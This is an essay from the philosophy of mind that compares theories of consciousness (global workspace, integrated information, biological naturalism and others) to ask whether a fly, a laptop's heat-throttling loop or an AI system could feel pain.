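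The remaining possibility is that the boundary of sentience is indeterminate. For some men with thinning hair, there is no correct answer to whether they are bald, even if someone counts every hair. "Sentient" might work the same way, with humans clearly included, rocks clearly excluded and insects in between. Block's doubts about a universal psychology give some support to this view. Indeterminacy would explain why several descriptions of pain's role seem equally good and why no single addition to the thermostat clearly makes it sentient.

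The problem with this view is that experience doesn't seem to be vague in the way baldness is. When a fly touches a hot plate, it seems that this either feels like something to the fly or doesn't, however people describe it. The earlier calculations of the probability that an animal is in pain also assume that the question has a yes-or-no answer. If it has none for flies, even a complete map of the fly's brain and a perfect record of its behaviour would not bring that probability any closer to 0 or 1.

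## What theories of consciousness require of a small system

A particular kind of organisation might mark where experience begins, though size and general complexity don't. Scientists have proposed several theories of what that organisation is, based mostly on research with people, who can report which stimuli they noticed. If one of these theories is right, researchers could in principle look inside a laptop or a fly for the feature it requires. The theories are about experience in general, so a fly with that feature could be in pain only if it also had experiences that felt bad.

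### Global workspace theory

Schwitzgebel says global workspace theory is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that mostly work separately. A little of their information enters a shared "workspace", which broadcasts it back to them and to systems for planning, reasoning, deciding and speaking. Birch (2020) explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that, on this theory, a representation becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, while more local processing stays unconscious. Much of the evidence comes from comparing people's brain activity when they notice a stimulus and when they miss it.

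The throttling loop has no workspace, since one reading goes into one formula and sets one allowance. The laptop as a whole comes slightly closer, because any program can read the temperature through the kernel, and Tomasik counts such sharing as broadcasting. But a workspace has limited capacity, so contents compete to enter it, and the winner reaches many systems at once. A laptop can make thousands of values available at the same time, and most programs never read the temperature.

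A fly's brain is a better match, because it combines information about harm, smell, hunger and memory in a single decision. It isn't clear whether that counts as *global* broadcasting. Birch asks how many receiving systems one could remove from a human brain, starting with speech and the understanding of other minds, before the rest stopped producing experience. If any broadcasting were enough, very simple robots would be conscious, while requiring the full human set would exclude every other animal. Choosing a point in between would require already knowing which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious.

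Some supporters apply the theory to machines anyway. Schwitzgebel writes that Stanislas Dehaene, its leading advocate, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

### Higher-order theories

According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. A brain can register a red light without the person being aware of it. Awareness requires a further representation, roughly "I am seeing red". In a version called perceptual reality monitoring, this further representation is a judgement that a sensory signal reflects the world rather than imagination or noise.

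The throttling loop represents the chip's temperature but not its own representations of it, and its running sum of past errors is also about temperature. A laptop does have programs that monitor other programs, though. An engineer could also add one line of code that rejects a reading of 300 °C as a sensor fault. This check would be a very crude form of reality monitoring, because it would be about the reading rather than the chip.

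Key (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, sets a higher standard by requiring "observer" networks that represent the brain's own sensory processing. The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron object in *Insect consciousness* (2016) that insects meet this standard if statistical summaries of sensory signals, or feedback to the sensory regions, are enough. They doubt that Key would be satisfied with this.

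An experiment on honey bees comes closer to what higher-order theories require. In 2013, Perry and Barron gave bees a visual task in which a correct choice earned a reward, a wrong one brought bitter quinine, and the bees could leave the trial without choosing. Leaving improved their results, especially when the task was hard, as if they knew when they were unsure. But Klein and Barron accept that a bee might leave by default whenever the two choices look equally attractive, without representing its own uncertainty. So there is no good evidence yet that insects meet the requirements of the stricter higher-order theories.

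### The attention schema and Windows Task Manager

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, which helps the brain control its attention. By attention he means the process in which signals compete for the brain's limited resources and the brain processes the winners in depth. The model leaves out the neurons and depicts attention as something mysterious and non-physical. In his theory, when people say that they are aware of an apple, they are reporting what this model contains.

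Tomasik compares the attention schema to Windows Task Manager, a program that lists what is running on a computer and how much processor time and memory each process uses. Processes compete for these resources, much as signals compete with each other in the brain. If a web browser takes most of the processor's time, the computer is in a sense attending to it. Task Manager represents this as a percentage, without showing how Windows divides up the time. Graziano thinks people can attend to something without being aware of it, and similarly, the browser can use most of the processor while Task Manager is closed. The user also has some control over this "attention" and can use Task Manager to lower a process's priority or end it.

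The comparison fails at this last step, because the user does the controlling. In Graziano's theory the brain uses the model to control its own attention, but Windows chooses which process to run next without using Task Manager. Tomasik suggests a version that would make these choices itself and predict when heavy use will turn on the fan. It would be easy to write, and might include a rule that lowers the priority of any background process that has taken more than 80 per cent of the processor's time for a minute. The laptop would then use a simplified model of its own "attention" for control, yet few people would think the new rule had made it aware of anything. Tomasik offers Task Manager only as one example among many.

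The throttling loop does not meet the requirement of Graziano's theory, because it divides power among components but has no model of how it does so. Klein and Barron cite experiments on selective attention in bees and flies. These are evidence of attention but not of a model of attention, so Graziano's theory can't settle whether flies are conscious until someone finds such a model or shows that flies lack one.

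### The midbrain model and its extension to insects

Most theories of human consciousness emphasise the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which insects don't have. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker instead places the basis of experience in the midbrain and nearby structures, which evolved much earlier. These structures combine information about the animal's surroundings, its movements and its needs into a single model of the animal in its world, and this model guides what it does next. Merker thinks the model gives the animal a point of view and so makes experience possible.

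An animal's own movement changes what it senses. When a fly turns left, the whole scene shifts to the right across its eyes. To tell whether anything outside has moved, the fly's brain must allow for the turn. Solving this problem once, in a model that combines the senses, takes less computation than solving it separately for each sense.

Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, argue that the insect brain performs the same tasks with different parts:

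| Task | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among the things around it | Superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain | Central complex |
| Tracking hunger and other needs | Hypothalamus and nearby structures | Clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Adjusting responses after experience | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Settling the competition between possible actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region that connects the others |

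If these structures are enough for experience in humans because of what they do, and insect brains do the same things, then insects can have experiences too. Neither the throttling loop nor the laptop qualifies, because neither moves itself around or models its body in a world. Klein and Barron's argument wasn't originally about pain, but they add that insects obviously feel pain in the basic sense of a sensation that protects the body from injury. They compare this kind of pain to hunger, which few people would deny to an animal they already considered conscious.

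Adamo (2016), in *Consciousness explained or consciousness redefined?*, objects that the same definition would make some self-navigating robots conscious. Others dispute whether the insect brain does what the midbrain does, and whether the midbrain is enough for consciousness even in humans.

The central complex resembles the superior colliculus in several ways. It combines spatial information from different senses, corrects for the insect's own motion, and is necessary for reaching and turning towards targets. But Adamo compares the central complex to the basal ganglia, which Klein and Barron match with the protocerebrum. Both comparisons could be right, since one region can share tasks with two others, but they show how much freedom researchers have in calling two brain regions analogous.

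*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, which rejects the claim that insects have feelings, also compares brains by the information-processing tasks they perform. But it uses the tasks that the human cortex performs and concludes that flies lack the connections needed for them. The two sides therefore agree on how to compare brains but disagree on which part of the human brain to use as the standard.

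The case for using the midbrain as the standard depends on human evidence that is hard to interpret. Merker relies heavily on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. Their carers told him that the children turned towards things, seemed to recognise people and responded emotionally to their siblings. Birch points out that these children have some cortex left, in varying amounts. They also can't report their experiences, so the argument rests on the assumption that their behaviour indicates experience, which is the kind of assumption a theory of consciousness was supposed to replace.

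Studies of people waking from anaesthesia have a similar weakness. Researchers found activity in the midbrain with very little in the cortex, but they judged patients to be conscious when they opened their eyes on command. Birch notes that unconscious people sometimes obey simple commands. Klein and Barron reply that the cortical activity was mostly in one area, the anterior cingulate, and that damage there doesn't usually remove consciousness. Their reply answers the objection about the cortex but doesn't address whether obeying a command shows consciousness.

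Blindsight is a more direct challenge. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly about objects there more often than chance. Their midbrain is intact, so it doesn't seem to be enough for visual experience. Klein and Barron answer that the midbrain supports the capacity for experience while the cortex supplies much of its content, so damage to the cortex can remove visual experience without removing the capacity.

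That answer protects the theory in humans but weakens its extension to insects. If the human midbrain needs the cortex to supply content, an insect with only the equivalent of a midbrain might have the capacity for experience but no content to experience. Klein and Barron can appeal to a suggestion by Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg that the mammalian cortex took over work that older structures once did alone. If so, an animal that never had a cortex would be quite unlike a person who has lost part of one. This is plausible, but we can't determine whether it is true from injuries in people who once relied on a cortex.

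Birch sees a general dilemma here. The human evidence is strongest for demanding conditions, such as a full human workspace, which no other animal meets. Less demanding conditions apply to more animals, but the evidence for them comes from people who can't report what they feel. He still treats the midbrain as a reason for precaution. In his 2024 book, he proposes that people should treat lab-grown human brain tissue as possibly sentient if it develops a working brainstem that produces sleep-wake cycles, and that the same should apply to an artificial equivalent of a brainstem.

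### Unlimited associative learning

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka look for an ability that would show that an animal's ancestors had already made the transition to consciousness. They model their approach on the chemist Tibor Gánti's work on the origin of life. Gánti proposed that a system that can pass on an unlimited variety of hereditary information must already have the other machinery of life.

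Ginsburg and Jablonka's marker for consciousness is unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations, for example that a light and a smell together mean danger though neither does alone. It can also link a new cue to one it has already learned, connect events separated in time, and revise what it has learned when the value of something changes. They argue that this requires several capacities, including binding features together, selective attention, short-term memory and a flexible system of values, and that together these are enough for minimal consciousness. An animal without the marker might still be conscious.

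Unlimited associative learning is a high standard because very simple systems can learn to avoid harm. Birch notes that rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain can do this, as can the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Flies can also connect an odour with a shock that comes after a gap, but this is only part of what the marker requires. The throttling loop in an overheating computer doesn't learn at all. A laptop could run a program that passed every test, but Ginsburg and Jablonka argue from what evolved animals need in order to learn this way, and a program might do it by other means.

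| Theory or marker | Throttling loop | Whole laptop | Fly | Feature that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No | Only on a loose reading | Unclear | Contents compete to reach many systems at once |
| Higher-order representation | No | Only crudely | Doubtful on strict versions | The system represents its own states |
| Attention schema | No | Crudely, if a monitoring program set priorities itself | Unknown | A model of attention helps to control it |
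| Midbrain model | No | No | Yes, according to Klein and Barron | One model combines the moving body, its surroundings and its needs |
| Unlimited associative learning | No | Not without special software | Partly shown | Open-ended learning about new combinations |

All five theories exclude the throttling loop, so anyone who accepts one of them has a reason to reject the idea that responding to heat is enough for pain, whatever they conclude about flies. The fly clearly meets the requirements of only the midbrain model, which has weaker evidence in humans than the workspace theory. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review newer work on insects' emotions, attention, prediction and sleep in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*. They think formal certainty is still impossible because researchers don't agree, even for humans, on which combination of abilities and brain functions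 produces consciousness.

### The small-network argument

The laptop's "crude" passes are an example of a wider problem that Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) describe in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. For each of the leading models of consciousness, they argue, one can build a tiny network that fits the model but that nobody would want to call conscious. If feedback between neurons is enough for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other are conscious. If synchronised firing is enough, a network of three neurons can be conscious. A thermostat, which they treat as a sensory neuron connected to an output neuron, fits the model of consciousness as a loop between perception and action.

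One of their examples has seven neurons. Three receive inputs, three compete with one another, and one controls how closely the winner has to match the input. Suppose the competing neurons stand for heat, food and light, and start with activities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. At each step, feedback from the inputs multiplies a neuron's activity by 1.2, and the other two neurons reduce it by 0.4 times their combined activity. Activity can't go below 0 or above 1. (The numbers are invented.) After one step the heat neuron's activity is

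1.2 × 0.90 − 0.4 × (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.72.

| Step | Heat | Food | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The heat neuron has won the competition, and it and its input now keep each other active. This is a simplified version of a model by Stephen Grossberg, who calls such a state resonant and proposes that all conscious states are resonant.

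Three more neurons would turn the network into a miniature global workspace. Each would receive the winner's signal. One would make a toy robot jump, another would store a memory, and the third would make the robot more cautious. Several inputs would then compete for a single place, and the winner would affect several systems at once. Supporters of the theory also use small models. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) describe a "minimal network", which they call highly simplified, to help explain why people fail to notice obvious things. If the theory is literally true of any system with a workspace, the ten-neuron robot has experiences.

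### Replies, and what they mean for the fly

Herzog and colleagues doubt that theories of consciousness can exclude tiny networks by adding the usual further requirements. Attention can be one extra input from a second small group of neurons. Requiring cognition doesn't exclude simple systems either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do. Size alone doesn't seem to matter, because a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no likelier to be conscious than a chain of three. A suitable network of nine neurons also scores high on a well-known measure of complexity. They accept that features like these may be necessary for consciousness but deny that they are sufficient.

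Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, set a more specific requirement. In their example, a foraging bee has to balance nectar, pollen, energy and danger. The value of each depends on her own hunger and the colony's needs, and the reward comes only when she gets back to the hive. They suggest that the mushroom bodies and central complex translate what she senses, needs and remembers into a common framework, the "phenomenal interface". Her brain uses this framework to estimate the value of each possible action in several respects, without simply adding everything into one score.

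A governor that adds points for video calls and subtracts points for heat is too simple to meet this standard. Klein and Barron think room-cleaning robots, slime moulds and pea plants probably fall short too. A cleaning robot may locate itself and map a room, but to meet the standard it must do so in the way the interface does. The nematode seems to fail because its drives mostly inhibit one another in parallel and never enter a common framework.

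When hungry flies crossed the electrified strip, one signal suppressed another, which looks more like the nematode's method than the bee's. This complicates the case for flies, though they may still use a common framework for other decisions. That is hard to check because Klein and Barron say the transformation the interface performs is not yet known, and they leave open whether a machine could perform it. They also assume from the start that activity in certain brain structures is enough for consciousness. Their richer requirement excludes the tiny networks, but it gives anyone who doubted the midbrain evidence little new reason to include the fly.

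A second reply is to accept that the tiny networks have a tiny amount of experience. The fly then has experience too, but so do the thermostat and many separate circuits inside the laptop. Herzog and colleagues ask what happens when someone connects two conscious networks of three neurons each. There might be one consciousness, two, or a new one for every group of neurons that meets the condition. A fly's brain contains a vast number of such groups, so the fly could have countless faint experiences without any single subject that feels the burn. Accepting that the fly has experience therefore doesn't make it easier to establish that it feels pain.

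The remaining option is to limit what the theory claims. Birch thinks the most natural reading of global workspace theory is that it explains which processes are conscious in healthy adult humans, who are conscious already. Turning a key starts a car only if the car has an engine. Similarly, broadcasting might determine which stimuli a human notices but produce no consciousness in a network of ten neurons. Grossberg similarly doesn't claim that every resonant state is conscious. This is probably the best-supported way to read the human experiments, but it means that neither the presence nor the absence of a workspace in a fly would show whether the fly feels anything.

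### The indicator method

Since no theory has won general agreement, one can also consult several at once. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues, lists 14 "indicator properties" for assessing AI systems. Four come from global workspace theory: specialised modules that work in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, broadcasting to all the modules, and attention that depends on the system's current state. Others include feedback in perception, monitoring that separates reliable signals from noise, and a model of attention that helps the system control its attention. The list also includes pursuing competing goals flexibly and modelling how the system's actions affect what it senses.

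Butlin, Long and colleagues look at how a system works inside, because behaviour is easy to imitate. The more indicators of consciousness a system has, the stronger a candidate it is, though no number of them proves that it is conscious. They found no strong candidate among the AI systems of 2023. As Schwitzgebel reports, they also saw "no obvious technological barriers" to building conscious AI according to a wide range of mainstream theories. Their 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, keeps the method and presents the indicators as a way to adjust confidence that a system is conscious.

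The method was made for AI, but it also applies loosely to the fly and the laptop. The fly does well on feedback, flexible goals and allowing for its own movements, but it is uncertain whether it meets the workspace and self-monitoring indicators. An ordinary laptop has modules that work in parallel but few of the other indicators. The method therefore sensibly ranks the fly above the laptop, and no one has to decide which theory is true.

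The small-network argument still applies to the indicator method. Each indicator can have a miniature version, and an engineer could put many of them into one small program, with ten neurons for the workspace, a line of code to reject bad readings and a rule that adjusts priorities. A workspace on the scale of a human brain may be a good marker of experience, but it is hard to believe that one made of ten neurons is, so assessors still have to judge how rich a feature must be before it counts. The method does give some protection against relying on a single mistaken theory. A miniature workspace would cause a small, correctable error in an assessor's confidence that the robot is conscious, rather than a verdict that it is.

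For AI, Birch would take an indicator more seriously if the system had learned to produce it without its designers deliberately building it in. This safeguard would rule out the assembled program, but a small network could still develop a small workspace through training.

Butlin, Long and colleagues also make the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, points out that current theories disagree on this, since some require particular physical structures and others allow consciousness to arise in many kinds of material. If the assumption is false, a machine could have all 14 indicators in their richest form and still feel nothing.

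## Whether function is enough for experience

Butlin and Long's working assumption would be false if two systems could have the same functional organisation but only one of them felt anything. In that case, a better description of pain's causal role would not help, because a system could fit even a complete description without feeling pain.

### Block's nation

The best-known case of this kind is in *The China Brain* (Block, 1978), an extract from *Troubles with Functionalism*. Block imagines an artificial human body with no brain. Radio links connect its senses and muscles to a billion people in China, who together carry out a machine table like Putnam's. Each person handles one entry in the table, and satellites display a letter to show everyone which state the system is in.

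Suppose the letter is K when a flame touches the body's hand. The one person with instructions for that combination radios the arm to pull back and changes the letter to R. In state R, other people follow instructions that make the body cry out, hold its hand and keep away from flames. If the table is right, the nation and the body together have the functional organisation of someone with a burnt hand. Yet nobody in the system has a burn, and most of the people don't know what the letters mean. Block doubts that the whole system feels anything. If it doesn't, functionalism wrongly implies that the system is in pain.

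Putnam could exclude the nation with his rule that a creature capable of pain must not divide into parts that each have the right organisation. Block answers by imagining beings smaller than atoms who fly ships that behave exactly like atoms. If a traveller's body gradually came to consist of these ships, she would presumably still feel pain, even though her parts now contained creatures that could feel it too.

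Another reply is that the argument needs more people than anyone can picture, so intuitions about such a crowd deserve little trust. According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that a machine table adequate to a human mind would need at least 10³⁰˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ people. The number is so large because the table needs an entry for every combination of inputs, and 100 million sensory cells that are each on or off already have about that many combinations.

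The task needs far fewer people if each one imitates a neuron instead of a table entry. Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped a fly brain with 139,255 neurons, so a small city could imitate the whole brain, with each resident telephoning certain others after receiving enough calls. If a resident takes ten seconds to do what a neuron does in a hundredth of a second, an escape that takes the fly one second would take the city about 17 minutes.

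Block's case shows that functionalism has a very odd consequence. That is a reason to want an argument for functionalism, but the oddness alone doesn't refute it. Most people would doubt that the city feels the heat, but someone who knew about neurons only as cells that pass on signals might also doubt that a brain feels anything, and would be wrong about human brains at least.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

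Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, offers such an argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a burn hurts. Chalmers defends the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences. Applied to pain, his "fading qualia" argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person is in agony, and that a silicon copy with the same organisation, neuron for neuron, feels nothing.
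2. Between the person and the copy there is a series of possible brains, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would.
3. All these brains have the same organisation, so they all produce the same behaviour, including the same complaints.
4. Somewhere along the series the agony disappears, either in a single step or gradually.
5. If it disappears in a single step, one neuron among 86 billion makes the difference between agony and nothing.
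6. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series feels only a faint tingle but sincerely insists on being in agony. This person reasons normally and is still completely wrong about what they feel.
7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the copy must feel something after all.

Chalmers uses the "dancing qualia" thought experiment to argue that a functional copy of a brain would have the same experience as the original. He imagines a switch that transfers control back and forth between part of a brain and a silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experience would change with every flip of the switch, and the person would never notice.

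The argument depends most on its sixth step. Some people with brain damage do deny that they are blind, but the damage has usually disturbed their thinking as well, whereas the person in the middle of the series thinks normally. Surveying the criticisms in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth cites Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on what a brain is made of, it will change as the neurons are replaced, and the person need not notice the change. Block is right that the sixth step doesn't prove this outcome impossible. But the step does make his position harder to accept, because he has to allow that people could be radically mistaken about whether they are in agony.

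Other critics doubt that any chip could do what the second step requires. Seth takes an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of chemicals that would damage them, so even their signalling helps keep the cell alive. Mogensen argues in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with this. The laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organisation, in which case the principle could be true without implying that silicon can feel.

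If the argument works when chips replace neurons, it should also work when people do, so anyone who accepts it should expect Block's nation to feel pain if it copied a brain neuron by neuron. The argument gives no reason to think the throttling laptop feels anything, because its cooling loop isn't a copy of anything conscious at any level of detail. Nor does it support Klein and Barron's comparison between insect brains and the human midbrain, since two structures can perform similar tasks without having the same organisation. It does support the claim that if a fly feels heat, a neuron-by-neuron copy of that fly does too, but it doesn't establish whether the fly feels heat.

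### Experience as physical cause and effect

According to integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, experience depends on how the parts of a physical system act on one another, whatever program the system runs. As Seth describes it, the theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects, which exists wherever a system forms a maximum of integrated information. Integrated information is how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts would do separately.

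As a simplified example, suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position. If A is on and B is off, A will certainly be off and B on at the next step. Cutting the connection from A to B and setting B at random lowers the probability of that next state from 1 to ½, a loss of one bit. Cutting the connection from B to A instead also loses one bit.

Suppose instead that B copies A, but B has no effect on A. Cutting the link from B to A loses no information, because there was no link in that direction. The measure is the information lost in the least damaging cut, so the one-way pair scores zero, while the pair with feedback scores one bit.

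According to integrated information theory, a purely one-way network has no experience, however sophisticated its output, and a tiny circuit with real feedback has a little. Conventional computers score very low because their logic gates mostly pass signals forward and each gate affects only a few others. Loading a new program changes the gates' states but not their wiring, so a laptop that simulated every neuron in a fly's brain would have almost no more experience than before. A chip whose physical parts affected one another as the fly's neurons do might have the fly's experience, because the theory's measure doesn't depend on what the parts are made of.

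The laptop may not score exactly zero, because its processor's fastest memory stores each bit in a pair of gates that hold each other in position, rather like A and B. If each pair counts, the chip contains many millions of tiny, separate experiences. None of them would be the laptop's pain, since the pairs are there whether the chip is hot or cold. Schwitzgebel describes the theory as potentially very liberal about machines, because it implies that some existing AI systems are slightly conscious and that engineers could build highly conscious ones. The neuroscientist Christof Koch accepts these implications.

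The fly's brain is full of feedback, so the theory presumably implies that it has some experience, but nobody can calculate how much. There are 2¹³⁹˒²⁵⁴ ways to divide its neurons into two groups, a number with almost 42,000 digits. Nobody has established which causal structures would be painful, either.

A common objection is that the theory implies that thermostats are conscious. Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, discusses it in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*. He doesn't think an odd result is enough to refute a theory, so he gives reasons to doubt this one. He argues that nobody would experience anything while time stood still, and that a thermostat that stays in one state is in effect frozen. He adds that its state represents temperature only to an outside observer, since replacing the sensor with a random number generator would change nothing else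 inside the device.

A reader replied to Brette that, under the version of the theory published in 2014, such a thermostat is not conscious because signals pass through it in only one direction. Brette answered that a thermostat is not exactly one-way if one includes its surroundings. The heater warms the room, and the room affects the sensor. The throttling loop closes similarly, through the chip's heat. But then the candidate for experience would be the thermostat and the room together, which is a stranger idea than a conscious thermostat.

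Under integrated information theory, an electronic thermostat with feedback between its gates would score above zero. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple gates could score higher than a brain while doing nothing of interest, and Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. Anyone who doubts that Block's nation is conscious should have at least as much doubt about the grid, since the nation behaves as if it were in pain.

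### Having something to lose

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, but he thinks a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense. He allows that life might not have to be based on carbon.

Seth argues in part that simulating a process usually doesn't reproduce it. For example, a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and Seth accepts that the comparison with storms holds only if experience isn't a computation. So this part of his argument cannot persuade someone who thinks experience is a computation.

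According to Seth, the brain constantly predicts signals from inside the body, and some of these predictions work as set points. If the body is colder than predicted, the person shivers until the error shrinks. He suggests that emotions feel good or bad because predictions of this kind serve to control the body, whereas the predictions behind vision serve mainly to find out what is there.

This is a negative feedback loop, as in the laptop. Since both have one, Seth distinguishes them by what the regulation maintains. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production, and neither car factories nor computers do it.

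When a fly overheats, the heat damages the proteins and membranes it needs to respond, and the fly must repair them or die. A computer chip runs a governor that keeps its temperature below a limit that engineers chose. Too much heat can destroy the chip, so it has something at stake in a limited sense, but it never repairs or replaces its own parts. It can also restart after a year switched off, while flies, with rare exceptions, cannot survive a year without metabolism.

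Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) proposed a less demanding condition in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They observed that machines usually pursue goals set by others, and suggested building robots whose overriding goal is to keep their own bodies in working order. The robots would be made of soft materials with sensors throughout, so they would be easy to damage and able to register the damage. Man and Damasio thought such a machine might acquire an equivalent of feeling, because its actions would affect whether it continued to exist.

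A cooling governor that holds down one temperature falls far short of this condition. A soft robot that met it would be a harder case. Seth agrees that physical robots could have real needs for energy and an intact body, but notes that they still wouldn't produce themselves. The robot's needs can't be dismissed only because an engineer gave it the goal of survival, since flies didn't choose that goal either but got it from natural selection.

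### Commentaries on Seth

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth that biology matters but rejects his emphasis on prediction. Seth draws on the free energy principle, roughly the idea that living things persist by keeping their sensory signals close to what they expect. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is the male funnel-web spider, which can live in its den for years and catch passing prey. Staying there minimizes surprises, but the male must leave to mate.

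Seth answered a similar objection in an earlier book by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't aimed at keeping anything the same. He gives the example of corals, which release eggs and sperm into the sea and never detect whether any were fertilised, so success doesn't bring them a smoother flow of sensations. His examples are convincing against the claim that all action serves prediction. They also complicate the appeal to self-maintenance, because an animal's behaviour serves its offspring as well as its own survival, and sometimes helps the offspring while endangering the animal.

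Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already build AI systems around predictive processing, as well as chips whose operation depends on continuous, finely timed signals. Kleiner sees a dilemma for biological naturalists. If they name a particular property, some machine may soon have it, but if they keep switching to whatever machines still lack, their view rests only on the current limits of technology.

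To escape this dilemma, he starts from Putnam's definition of pain but allows any mathematical description in place of the machine table. Biological naturalism is then the claim that no such description captures what it takes to feel pain. If so, no machine that engineers build from a formal description could feel pain. It would also hinder the study of insects, because biologists could not write down what creatures in pain have in common and then look for it in a fly.

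*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and to the unexpected abilities of very simple systems. It concludes that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. Seth also discusses some of these hybrids, including xenobots, which are small moving assemblies of frog cells built by researchers. Xenobots are both alive and artificial, so they fit his view, but they make "machine" a poor name for what he wants to exclude. *Steam-engine naturalism* criticises Seth for trying to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness, though he claims less than that.

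### The bacterium test

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a single cell with no neurons, but it has far more at stake than a laptop and protects itself on its own behalf. It feeds, rebuilds its parts and keeps its internal chemistry within limits. When it swims towards a harmful chemical, it changes direction more often until it happens to be heading away. In sudden heat, it makes extra proteins that repair or remove damaged ones. It steers using a form of integral control, like the term in the power allocator's formula that adds up past errors.

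If this kind of function is enough for feeling, then bacteria feel. The biochemist Nick Lane comes close to accepting this conclusion. As Seth describes it, Lane proposes that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane provides a single reading of how well the cell is doing in its surroundings, and that this could be a physical basis for feeling. The voltage depends on the cell's metabolism and helps to drive it, so it is much more closely tied to survival than a chip's temperature reading.

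A cell could register how well it is doing without feeling anything. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, finds that there is a plausible case for feeling in all living things, but that a gap remains between responding to what is good or bad for an organism and feeling it as good or bad. In a single cell, this is the same gap as the one between nociception and pain.

People under deep anaesthesia are a further problem for the view that life is enough for experience. They are alive and their cells regulate themselves, yet they seem to feel nothing. Lane suggests that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy. If he is right, feeling depends on those processes, and a body can stay alive while they are too disrupted to produce feeling.

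If flies feel and bacteria don't, something besides life must explain the difference. Seth doesn't claim that all living things feel, and he mostly leaves this question open, but he suggests that some living things may not need to combine many kinds of signal from the body and the environment to survive. Flies do combine such signals, as when hunger and the smell of food together suppress their response to shock. But combining signals is a functional property that a robot can also have.

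Seth can reply that a conscious system must both be alive and combine signals in this way. That would exclude bacteria and robots and leave flies as candidates. The view is consistent, but comparing flies with bacteria supports only the requirement to combine signals, because both are alive. To support the requirement of being alive, Seth notes that every known conscious system is alive. This is weak evidence, because every known conscious system also has neurons and descends from the same ancestor, and we can't tell which of these features matters when all of them are present in every case.

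*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) raises a related difficulty. On one version of biological naturalism, computers lack something, such as a metabolism, without which they cannot reach the functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. Consciousness then depends on the sophistication itself, so a machine that achieved it by other means would qualify. A biological naturalist can avoid this conclusion by insisting that living material matters even when the sophistication is equal. They must then explain why it matters, and being alive can't be the whole explanation if bacteria feel nothing.

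### Which premise each position rejects

The third premise of the parity argument was that if responding to harm in a certain way makes one system feel pain, it makes every system that responds that way feel pain too. Seth, like Man and Damasio, can reject this premise. A protective response might produce pain only in a system that is alive, or that has something to lose, just as striking a match starts a fire only where there is oxygen.

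| Position | The fly | The throttling laptop | Effect on the parity argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fine-grained organisation, same experience (Chalmers) | Undecided | No support for pain | Accepts the third premise only for exact functional copies, which the first two premises don't describe |
| Integrated information theory | Probably some experience | Separate specks at most, none of them the laptop's pain | Accepts the third premise, but denies that a response to harm ever makes a system a subject of pain |
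| Something at stake (Man and Damasio) | A candidate | No | Rejects the third premise, but a vulnerable robot could take the laptop's place |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | A candidate | No | Rejects the third premise for anything that isn't alive |
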